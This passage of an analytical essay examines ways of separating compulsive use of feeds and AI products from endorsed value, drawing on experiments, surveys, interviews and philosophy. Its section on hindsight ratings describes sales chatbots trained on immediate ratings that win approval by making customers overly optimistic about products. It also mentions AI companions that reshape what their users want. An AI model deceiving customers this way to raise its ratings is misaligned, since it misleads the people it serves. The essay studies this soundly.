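In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assumed that this was the whole immediate effect of temptation. If people went on using the apps less, the effects of habit would build up until the long-run reduction was

$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

which is 31% of 153. The calculation does not depend on putting a price on temptation, but the model gives one. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes, a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would bring use down to what people would have chosen in advance.

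The 48 minutes is an estimate from the model. The model also implies that the effect of the limits should have grown to about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks, as the habit weakened, but it declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. So although the 16% was measured, the 31% is an extrapolation that the later weeks of the experiment don't support. The estimate may also be too low, because people who extended their limits were presumably still giving in to some temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations produced larger figures.

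Individual estimates also vary widely around the average. The model attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers inferred this variation from how strict people's limits were, so a person who set no limits counts as having no self-control problem, even if she had one without knowing it.

The surveys also guided people to set limits that matched the amount of use they called ideal, and the researchers think the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. The researchers excluded the 5% of volunteers who already used an app to limit their phone use. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when most participants were using their phones more than usual, and before short videos had spread to most platforms. The participants were not typical of American adults, but reweighting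 the results to resemble the population made the estimated problem larger.

Even a 31% reduction would not mean that people would be better off without the apps. The estimated loss from overuse in the model is $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to have the limits. Across all American social media users, that comes to about $20 billion a year, less than half of the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to them. The loss is small because people don't value the extra minutes much either way. The experiment could not measure the effects of years of heavy use, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

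### Who asks for a limit, and why

Naive users don't foresee the temptation and so won't ask for limits. Allcott and colleagues tested for naivety by asking people to predict their use over the coming weeks and paying them a little for accuracy. People who had no limits and weren't paid to cut back underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, although the researchers had just told them their recent average. The model implies that people foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation. Comparing a person's forecast with her actual use can therefore reveal a problem even if she would never ask for help, but it can't show that she regrets the extra minutes, since she may have found something she was glad to watch.

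Forecasts and limits are probably least informative about young people. Allcott and colleagues warn that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits.

Some people ask for a commitment without needing one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that would cost them money if they exercised too little. Many signed, and they exercised more. But the researchers also offered contracts with a financial penalty for going to the gym too often, and about half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. It is hard to imagine a self-control problem that calls for both. Carrera and her co-authors suggested in an earlier version of the paper that some people sign because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they misjudge the contract's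 value. Making people more aware of their self-control problems also reduced demand for the contracts, the opposite of what one would expect if people signed because they understood those problems.

Allcott and colleagues replied that their participants kept resetting and using their limits for twelve weeks, rather than signing up once for something unfamiliar. This is a good answer to the worry about confusion but a weaker one to the worry about politeness, because the participants knew throughout that an app was recording their use for the researchers.

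Carrera and her co-authors recommend measuring how much people value a bonus for cutting back, which is a more reliable test than offering a restriction. Suppose a woman expects to earn $50 from the bonus by giving up an hour of scrolling a day. If she had no self-control problem, the offer would be worth less than $50 to her, because she would lose some time she enjoys. If she would rather have the offer than $60 in cash, she must value the pressure to stop. Allcott and colleagues used people's valuations of the bonus in this way and found even larger self-control problems than the limits had suggested.

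A sincere commitment can still be a mistake. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income people could open a savings account, choosing a savings plan and a penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients broke their plan and lost money. One explanation is that they chose penalties too small to keep them saving but large enough to hurt. If so, their advance choice did not show what was best for them, because they had misjudged how they would behave.

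People don't always make advance choices calmly. A woman who watches celebrity gossip videos might block them on her way home from an evening with friends, while she is still ashamed, and remove the block the next night. A limit she kept choosing on several ordinary days would be better evidence of what she values.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

A personal limit doesn't help someone who uses an app mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. The students' choices could have real consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

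| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| I leave and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| I leave after the researchers have offered other participating students at my university money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at my university leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would need $55 to give up the app, so that is its value to her by the usual method of revealed preference. But she would also pay to have it gone from her campus. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave their platform.

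The researchers asked students who would prefer a world without TikTok or Instagram why they still used the platform. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. Addiction or poor self-control came up in 33% of the answers about TikTok and 11% of those about Instagram.

The students' answers suggest a source of unwanted use that is neither craving nor value. A student may open Instagram every evening, calmly and as planned, because her friends arrange everything there. She may endorse opening it while they all use it, and still wish that none of them did. She would refuse a limit because it would cut her off from her friends, so an observer who relied on limits would wrongly conclude that she was satisfied. Visits are just as misleading, because they depend partly on what else someone could do. If Leo's friends all moved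 to the app, he would get less out of evenings elsewhere and would visit more, even if the app had not improved.

Companies can exploit this by making life worse for people who don't use their product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show texts from Android phones in green bubbles and texts from other iPhones in blue, so that owners of other phones stand out.

An agreement to leave together might not last. The students still wanted $39 or $37 to leave after the others had received offers to do so, which suggests that many would like to stay while their classmates leave. Bursztyn and colleagues think that some may enjoy being among the few with access.

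Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave the platform. Instagram users who declined were less likely to want a world without it. The researchers had told students that a university-wide departure would happen only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up, and no university reached that number. Students asked about Instagram had put the chance of a departure at 45% on average, so most of them probably took the question seriously.

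The students' answers to a simpler, hypothetical question were less consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60% would pay for everyone on campus to leave. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it and 46% would pay. The size of the effect for each platform is therefore uncertain. The method doesn't produce negative values for every product, however, as users still valued map apps after imagining that everyone had given them up.

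A further experiment supports the idea that people are partly attached to the other users on an app. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked people how much they would value other social apps if they lost TikTok. Participants valued the other apps substantially more if a US ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left.

### Return visits

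A company can track return visits without asking users anything. These visits would be good evidence of value if the reflective self decided every visit, as in Kleinberg's model. Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues, all at Meta, dropped that assumption in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They assumed that people return on impulse as well as for value, but that the impulse fades sooner. For example, silly clips may lead someone to reopen an app an hour later, while a useful article may bring her back the next week.

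They expressed this with a formula that economists and seismologists also use for events that trigger further events, such as earthquakes. The rate at which a user visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her earlier visits, each at a time $t'$. On average, an earlier visit prompts $\alpha_1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through value, and both numbers depend on what the feed showed her. The impulse effect fades at the rate $\beta_1$, which is faster than the rate $\beta_2$ at which the value effect fades.

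In their simulations, the researchers set $\beta_1$ to 4 and $\beta_2$ to 1. If time is in days, 98% of the impulsive returns then happen within a day, but only 63% of the returns for value. A visit full of gripping clips might have $\alpha_1$ = 0.4 and $\alpha_2$ = 0.1, and a visit full of useful articles might have the reverse. Each directly prompts half a return visit on average. After the first day, however, 100 gripping visits prompt only about 4 more visits, while 100 useful ones prompt about 15. A platform could therefore tell the two kinds apart by the timing of returns, but not by their total over a week.

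Agarwal and colleagues proved that $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are identifiable from the timing of visits if the two effects fade at different rates, the feed shows sufficiently varied content, and what it shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a feed that learns from every visit. When the researchers made the two effects fade at the same rate in a simulation, their method could not separate impulse from value.

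They tested the method only on artificial data they generated from the same formula. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person opening an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many. They suggest combining the data of people who behave alike, but this works only if those people also want the same things.

The greater difficulty is that, even if the timing of visits shows one influence fading quickly and another slowly, calling the slow one "value" is an assumption. In the phone experiment, the effects of past use were still measurable more than three weeks after the payments ended. This method would count such a long-lasting habit as value. According to Robinson and Berridge, cues can trigger a craving for a drug years after the last dose. A student's fear of missing out doesn't fade quickly either if friends post every day.

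Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone may return regardless of how their last visit went. They still expect it to be a better guide than clicks or viewing time when averaged over many users, and cite evidence that people who get more out of a platform tend to stay longer. That expectation is reasonable for a news app whose readers leave when they are bored, but less so for an AI companion if its users grow sadder at parting while enjoying the conversations less.

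Return visits are more informative when considered alongside a choice the user made in advance. A woman who opens an app every day for three months and rarely extends the 20-minute limit she set is probably glad of those 20 minutes. Another may delete the app every Sunday night and reinstall it on Monday, yet have just as many return visits.

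## Surveys, hindsight ratings and interviews about values

A platform could also ask the woman who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday what she wants. Companies and researchers have asked users in many ways, from a single tap after a video to a fifteen-minute interview. The answers help distinguish compulsion from value only if compelled users would answer differently from contented ones and little else affects the answers.

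### One question after a video

The shortest format is the item survey, a question about one post or video the user has just seen. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Platforms ask a small random sample of users, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions to rank posts for everyone. The random sample is an advantage over clicks and comments, which come mostly from a small group of very active users.

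The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose viewers find half of all videos worth their time. If a model with that correlation split the videos in half by predicted answer, viewers would find about 60% of the top half worthwhile and about 40% of the bottom half.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent system in which randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta had previously guessed interests from behaviour, and 48.3% of the matches it predicted were correct, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. In a test on more than 10 million users, the new model raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

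Meta's results show that asking people improves a guess at their interests, but a compulsion can match someone's interests perfectly. Imagine two women who each watch an hour of celebrity gossip a night. One is happy with the habit and the other wishes she could give it up. They might answer some common questions like this:

| Question | Happy with the habit | Wishes she could give it up |
|---|---|---|
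| Does this video match your interests? | Yes | Yes |
| Did you enjoy it? | Yes | Probably yes |
| Do you want more videos like it? | Yes | Yes at midnight, perhaps no the next morning |
| Was it worth your time? | Yes | Perhaps no |

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of "the user's true satisfaction". Even if that were right, both women could be satisfied with a video when it ends. Only the last two questions have much chance of telling them apart, and only if the second woman thinks before she answers.

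Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that when people are asked to rate, on a five-point scale, whether something was worth their time, they rarely choose anything but 4 or 5, because "worth your time" is a low bar. Someone who found a video barely worthwhile could easily give the same answer as someone who loved it. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative answer and four positive ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

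Several platforms have also experimented with the wording of survey questions until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. A platform may have good reasons to show less misinformation, but if it picked the question for that purpose, the answers aren't independent evidence of what users endorse.

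Choosing questions by their effect on return visits is even riskier. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted whether users would keep coming back, and Meta cites better retention as evidence that its survey works. But people who feel compelled to use an app also come back. If a question identified unwanted use and the platform acted on the answers, visits might fall, so a company that judged questions by retention could discard the most useful one.

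### A minute of scrolling and ten coins

Giving people a budget can keep them from approving of everything. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, did this with young Americans who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

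The researchers analysed the answers of 20 people aged 19 to 24. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, judged mainly by the outlet's reliability, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who didn't have one. Their definition of a gap may also have been too broad. They counted one when someone engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving that kind no more than one coin. Ten coins among eight posts is little more than one coin each, so if the researchers applied the rule to each kind of post separately, a person could meet the coin condition without wanting to avoid any of the posts. An angry comment would also count as engagement.

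A gap between the results of the two tasks doesn't show compulsion either. Participants had one minute and were told to act on instinct in the first task, but had time to think in the second. Someone who clicks on a conspiracy theory out of curiosity but wouldn't want a feed full of them may have no problem with self-control.

In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into a feed for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative. Kim and colleagues hoped that people would be less tempted to make themselves look good when choosing for somebody else. On average, the feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by total engagement did. They also resembled that feed less than random arrangements of the posts did. But people's choices for a stranger may not match what they value for themselves. For example, a woman might put science articles in a stranger's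 feed and still be glad of the silly videos in her own.

Four of the 20 arranged posts much as an engagement-based feed would. Two did so deliberately, one of them because a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. A platform that saw only these two people's choices would wrongly conclude that they cared little about accuracy.

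### Ratings after the consequences

People can also misjudge an answer or a video because they don't yet know what its consequences will be. Some platforms therefore ask users about their last session when they next open the app. This gives users time to regret the session, but it misses anyone who regretted it enough to stop using the app.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied the same idea to the training of AI assistants. They studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. If a developer trains such a chatbot on ratings that customers give straight after the conversation, it can earn high ratings by making customers too optimistic. The researchers proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the rating until the outcome is known but simulates the outcome, so that nobody has to make a bad purchase. It works in three steps:

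1. A language model plays a customer, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks the resolution she needed.
3. The simulated customer compares two such experiences, knowing how each turned out, and the developer trains the chatbot on her choice.

Liang and colleagues scored each customer's result as follows:

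$$
U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item fails to meet her requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable item}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if the item meets it} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose a customer is considering a $1,000 television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800. She scores 0.8 if the $1,000 set meets her requirement and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot has persuaded her that there is a 90% chance it will, she expects (0.9 × 0.8) − 0.1 = 0.62, so she leaves happy. If the real chance is 20%, customers like her will average (0.2 × 0.8) − 0.8 = −0.64. A rating given on the spot therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her estimate. In the simulation, the television's features don't depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating no longer improves its rating.

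The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return it. The researchers calculated a regret rate from these returns.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
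|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score, $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked only straight after the decision would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Hindsight could help with some compulsive use in the same way. Leo, who keeps scrolling a feed after he has lost interest, may rate his visit fairly well at midnight and badly the next morning, when he is tired. But the shoppers changed their ratings because they learned a fact, and many people who use something compulsively already know the facts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows what the drug does to him. If he condemns last night's dose this morning, it is probably because his craving has faded, and it may return by evening.

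A simulated rating would be less useful here than a real one, because a language model would have to predict whether Leo would regret the night before, which is what the developer wants to find out. The shopping experiment did not have this problem because the researchers had told each person what to look for, so it was clear what counted as a good result.

Hindsight ratings also fail if the experience changes the standard by which a person judges it. Suppose an isolated man starts talking to an AI companion to practise making friends. A year later he has no friends and no longer wants any, and he rates the companion five out of five. Like the models of feeds, Liang and colleagues' method assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed, so it can't represent this change. A developer could detect it only by asking the man at the start what he wanted and comparing that with his later answer.

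Even a sincere rating depends on when someone gives it. A student may regret every party the next morning but be glad ten years later that she went.

### Ranking a feed by declared values

A platform could ask people what they value in general, rather than asking about one video or one evening at a time, and rank everything accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Twitter/X, using a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that includes caring, tradition, pleasure and wealth.

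A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. Users set a weight for each value, from −1 if they want less of it to 1 if they want more. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone sets caring to 1 and pleasure to −0.5. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser that scores 6 for caring and 2 for pleasure gets 6 − 1 = 5, while a joke that scores 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure gets −3.

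The researchers first tested whether people could recognise the result. For 141 participants, they ranked posts from each person's own feed by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. They showed this feed next to the platform's own ranking, without labels, and asked which contained more of that value. People chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. A user who describes her values in detail may therefore find it hard to tell whether the feed reflects them.

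Among the participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the new order and the platform's was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation doesn't establish this, because almost any ranking that ignored engagement would have a correlation near zero. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed built from their answers, and people may recognise such a feed without preferring it or being glad of it a month later.

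Sliders could separate the two women who watch gossip if the one who wants to stop turned pleasure down, but this would also remove the comedy and football highlights she is happy to watch. The weights apply to what a post expresses, while compulsion depends on how a particular person responds to it. Someone who turned caring up to the maximum, for example, could find herself unable to stop reading appeals for sick children.

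### Interviews about what matters in a choice

A list of 19 words also doesn't show what people mean by them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find out by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. The paper calls these criteria attentional policies. Drawing on Charles Taylor, it counts a criterion as part of someone's values only if it matters to that person for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that the two of you could talk intimately there, but only the second criterion is one of your values.

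This makes it easier to see when people mean different things by the same word. For example, honesty may involve watching for ways a listener could misunderstand them for one person, and noticing whether they feel at ease with what they are saying for another.

In their study, participants first chose one of three difficult questions a user might ask an AI assistant. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old ignored his homework for the computer, and the third asked about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol in January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participants about what the assistant should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing lay behind it, and if they got stuck, it could ask about a time they had acted on the value or a person they admired. The chatbot then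 listed the person's attentional policies on a short card, which the person could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started from a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

Participants then helped decide which values were wiser. The researchers define one value as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser.

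When a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values in what they call a moral graph. For instance, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best-supported values. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D also gains from the votes for A. In the abortion case, a value called "informed autonomy" moved towards the top as more people voted, whereas a simple count of votes would have moved it down slightly. Participants who had had or considered an abortion expressed this value more often than any other value. The process therefore gave weight to relevant experience, at least in this example, although nobody had decided in advance whose experience should count.

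The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. The process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair after seeing it on the graph. These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process. The researchers hadn't yet trained an assistant on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would like its advice.

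### Would an interview filter out an addiction?

Edelman and colleagues hope that richer descriptions of value will distinguish what people value from their addictions and passing fads, though they call this approach "still mostly theoretical". The interview helps make this distinction. The addicts Robinson and Berridge describe notice reminders of a drug wherever they go, but few would say that noticing them is part of living well. If they answered honestly, those reminders would not appear on their cards.

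However, a better-worded description of the same habit could pass. Suppose a man who drinks too much tells the chatbot that he goes to the bar because he needs a drink. When the chatbot asks what good thing the drink makes possible, he says he looks for moments when people stop pretending and talk honestly. That would make a good card, and he may be sincere. But a contented regular who has two beers a week could have the same card, and it would not show whether either of them could stay at home.

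For some purposes this is fine, since an assistant could use the card to help him find honest conversation elsewhere. But the card would leave out his craving, so a developer would learn very little from it about whether to count his visits to the bar as evidence of what he endorses.

The 500 interviews couldn't test this, because participants were considering how an AI should advise someone else. A direct test would be to interview two groups of smokers, one with a record of trying to quit and one that had never wanted to. If readers could tell from the cards alone which group each smoker belonged to, the cards would contain some information about compulsion. It might be simpler to ask each smoker whether they would rather lose the desire to smoke, as Frankfurt's account suggests.

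### Who answers, and who supplies the words

All these formats depend on who responds. Meta adjusts for people who ignore its surveys by giving some users' answers more weight than others'. This can work when the company can identify respondents who resemble the people who don't answer. It can fail with users like Nora and Leo, whose visits to an app look identical. Suppose an app has 1,000 users like each of them. Five percent of the Noras answer a survey, and all of them say their visit was worthwhile. Only 1% of the Leos answer, all saying it wasn't, because the rest are already absorbed in the next video. The platform receives 50 positive answers and 10 negative ones, so it concludes that 83% of visits are worthwhile, when the true figure is 50%. Weighting can't correct this, because the platform can't tell from its records which users are Leos.

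Even fewer people use controls that they must find for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users change how their feed ranks posts, apart from choosing whom to follow.

People also give answers that flatter them. Workshop participants had often seen significant differences between the answers when people were asked whether a post made them angry and when they were asked whether it would make others angry. Survey designers have long used indirect questions like the second to get around people's reluctance to admit things about themselves. But the indirect question measures something else, since a person may feel no anger at a post they think would anger others.

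The sliders have the same problem. When participants could set all 19 sliders, they increased unselfish values in their feeds much more than values such as wealth and power. They may really have wanted this, or they may have wanted the researchers to think well of them. If the settings controlled their real feeds for a month, a false answer would remove posts they enjoyed.

People sometimes have no settled answer until someone asks. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, compared two ways of offering to hide like counts on posts. When the feature was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% kept it when it was on by default. At most one of these figures can be close to the share who would choose hidden likes after thinking it over, and both may be far off.

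An interview gives people more time to think, but putting a value into words can change it, as Taylor pointed out. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said the exercise had made them realise that their feed didn't always contain things they cared about. Many of Klingefjord and colleagues' participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The conversation may have uncovered a value they already held or given them an attractive way of describing themselves.

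The interviewer's influence is a particular concern when the interviewer is an AI. GPT-4 chose the follow-up questions, wrote the cards and composed the stories about people becoming wiser. The researchers had told it to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to good storytelling. The researchers acknowledge this and say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. A test could show half the participants a story in which someone moves from the first value to the second, and the other half an equally well-written story in which someone moves back. If most people in both groups thought the character had become wiser, that would suggest the stories were swaying their votes.

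## Whether reflective endorsement should overrule choice

Even if a platform solved all these problems and knew exactly which habits each user endorsed, it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge when a user kept choosing something else. The argument about clicks and votes assumes, as its third premise, that a system ought to serve what a person endorses. Philosophers and economists have given several reasons to doubt this.

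### Huckleberry Finn's better feelings

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He thinks it over, concludes that he ought to report Jim, and sets off to do it, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he finds that he can't. He tells them the man on the raft is white and leads them to think it is his father, sick with smallpox. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

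The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (Llobera, 2017) quotes their definition, in which the akratic action is better than the one the person's best judgment recommends. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's feelings point the right way because his time on the raft has shown him that Jim hopes, worries and suffers as he does, not merely by luck. He responds to this without ever putting it into words, so his considered judgment leaves out the most important thing he has learned.

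If Arpaly is right, people's behaviour can contain information that their reflection lacks. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up. An assistant that acted only on what Huck endorsed would have sent the letter.

Shame can mislead reflection in a smaller way. A man who was raised to believe that dancing is wicked, and still believes it, might watch dance videos most evenings. Watson's account would discount his guilt if he didn't think watching them was wrong, but he does. If his feed were set to follow that judgment, he would lose a harmless pleasure because of a mistaken belief.

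Defenders of endorsement can reply that Huck reflected badly, because he never asked whether anyone can own Jim, and that what should count is what he would endorse if he thought better and knew more. This keeps the premise, but somebody then has to decide what better thinking would conclude. That person could also be wrong, since most of the respectable adults Huck knew would have told him to send the letter.

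Huck's story is also a weak argument for serving choices. Many people who shared his beliefs acted on them, so a system that served choices would have helped the slave-catchers. Huck's mistake would also have harmed Jim, whereas a mistaken judgment about dance videos mostly harms the man who makes it, and he can reverse it next week. The example does show that we can't tell from a conflict between someone's conduct and their judgment which of the two is wrong. Anyone who wants to give endorsement priority needs a further reason to trust it in the case at hand.

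### The inner rational agent

Economists face a similar difficulty when a person's choices conflict. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups had the same options for what to take home, so something irrelevant seems to have influenced them, but we can't tell from this which price was the mistake.

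A common response to conflicts between choice and reflective endorsement is to treat them as errors and reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach, called preference purification, relies on an imaginary agent who is perfectly rational and always knows what it wants, but sits inside a psychological shell that distorts behaviour. People do sometimes think slowly and carefully, but no psychological evidence shows that careful thought produces a complete and consistent ranking of their options.

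Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently on a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more to him, he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish and can follow it without making an error in reasoning. So there may be no fact about which dish Joe "really" prefers.

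Deciding in advance doesn't necessarily bring people closer to a true preference. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever time of day the snack would arrive.

This objection is much stronger against purifying everyday inconsistencies than against taking an addict's word. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model of two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A distinction in Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) helps to explain why. A hidden preference may be one that a person has but doesn't act on, or one that she would have under better conditions. Thoma thinks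 it implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has consistent preferences underneath. Hypothetical preferences may have little to do with what someone cares about now. A person who already knew everything in print might have no wish to read, but that doesn't make reading worthless to her today.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving and can report that he does, but a viewer who has never thought about her habit has no such attitude to report. The claim that she would endorse stopping is about what she would think if she reflected on it, and she may never do so.

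### Bernheim's defence and Sugden's alternative

In 2016, Bernheim also called true preferences a fiction. He thinks people weigh the many parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. He would set a choice aside only if it rested on a misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as full of bananas when it actually contains pears, so her choice deserves no deference. But if she chose a fruit knowing what it was like to eat, an observer who disagreed would just have a different opinion about what makes a life good.

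Once Bernheim has removed the misunderstandings, he leaves the remaining conflicts unresolved. If a person would accept $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. He treats endorsement the same way. Suppose Norma drinks wine at a party and says she wishes she could get herself to drink less. Bernheim takes this to mean that she would choose soda if she could commit herself beforehand. He counts this as one of her choices and gives it no special authority over her choice of wine.

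Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method, understood in this way, survives the objection to assuming an inner rational agent. But the method gives an uncomfortable result for the unwilling addict. He would choose the cure in advance and the drug when the craving came, so neither counts as better for him unless an economist gives more weight to his rejection of the drug. Giving it more weight assumes that reflective endorsement should overrule choice, which is the point in dispute.

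Sugden's proposal doesn't use preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, as Thoma describes it, people are better off whenever they gain options and lose none. An optional time limit meets this criterion because nobody has to use it, but removing autoplay for everyone doesn't, because some users lose a feature. The criterion can't be used to rank two sets of options unless one contains everything in the other. An extra tempting video at midnight also qualifies as an improvement, although in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it makes the evening worse for anyone who has to resist it.

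### Approval that a product has shaped

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, which people unintentionally form to fit what is available to them, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum wrote about women in India who had come to regard low pay or a violent husband as a normal part of life, and argued that their acceptance didn't make these conditions good for them. A woman in that position could sincerely endorse her situation in any interview.

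Much milder influences can also produce approval. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) recounts an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Asking Mary whether she endorses her plan would make the employer's decision look right in both cases.

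People use feeds and AI companions every day, so these products have far more opportunity than an enrolment form to shape what their users approve of. The isolated man who stopped wanting friends would approve of his AI companion, so asking him whether he endorses the change, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, is not enough.

Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence itself. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the gap at time $t$ between the preferences that a person is likely to have with the system and those they would be likely to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must satisfy

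$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

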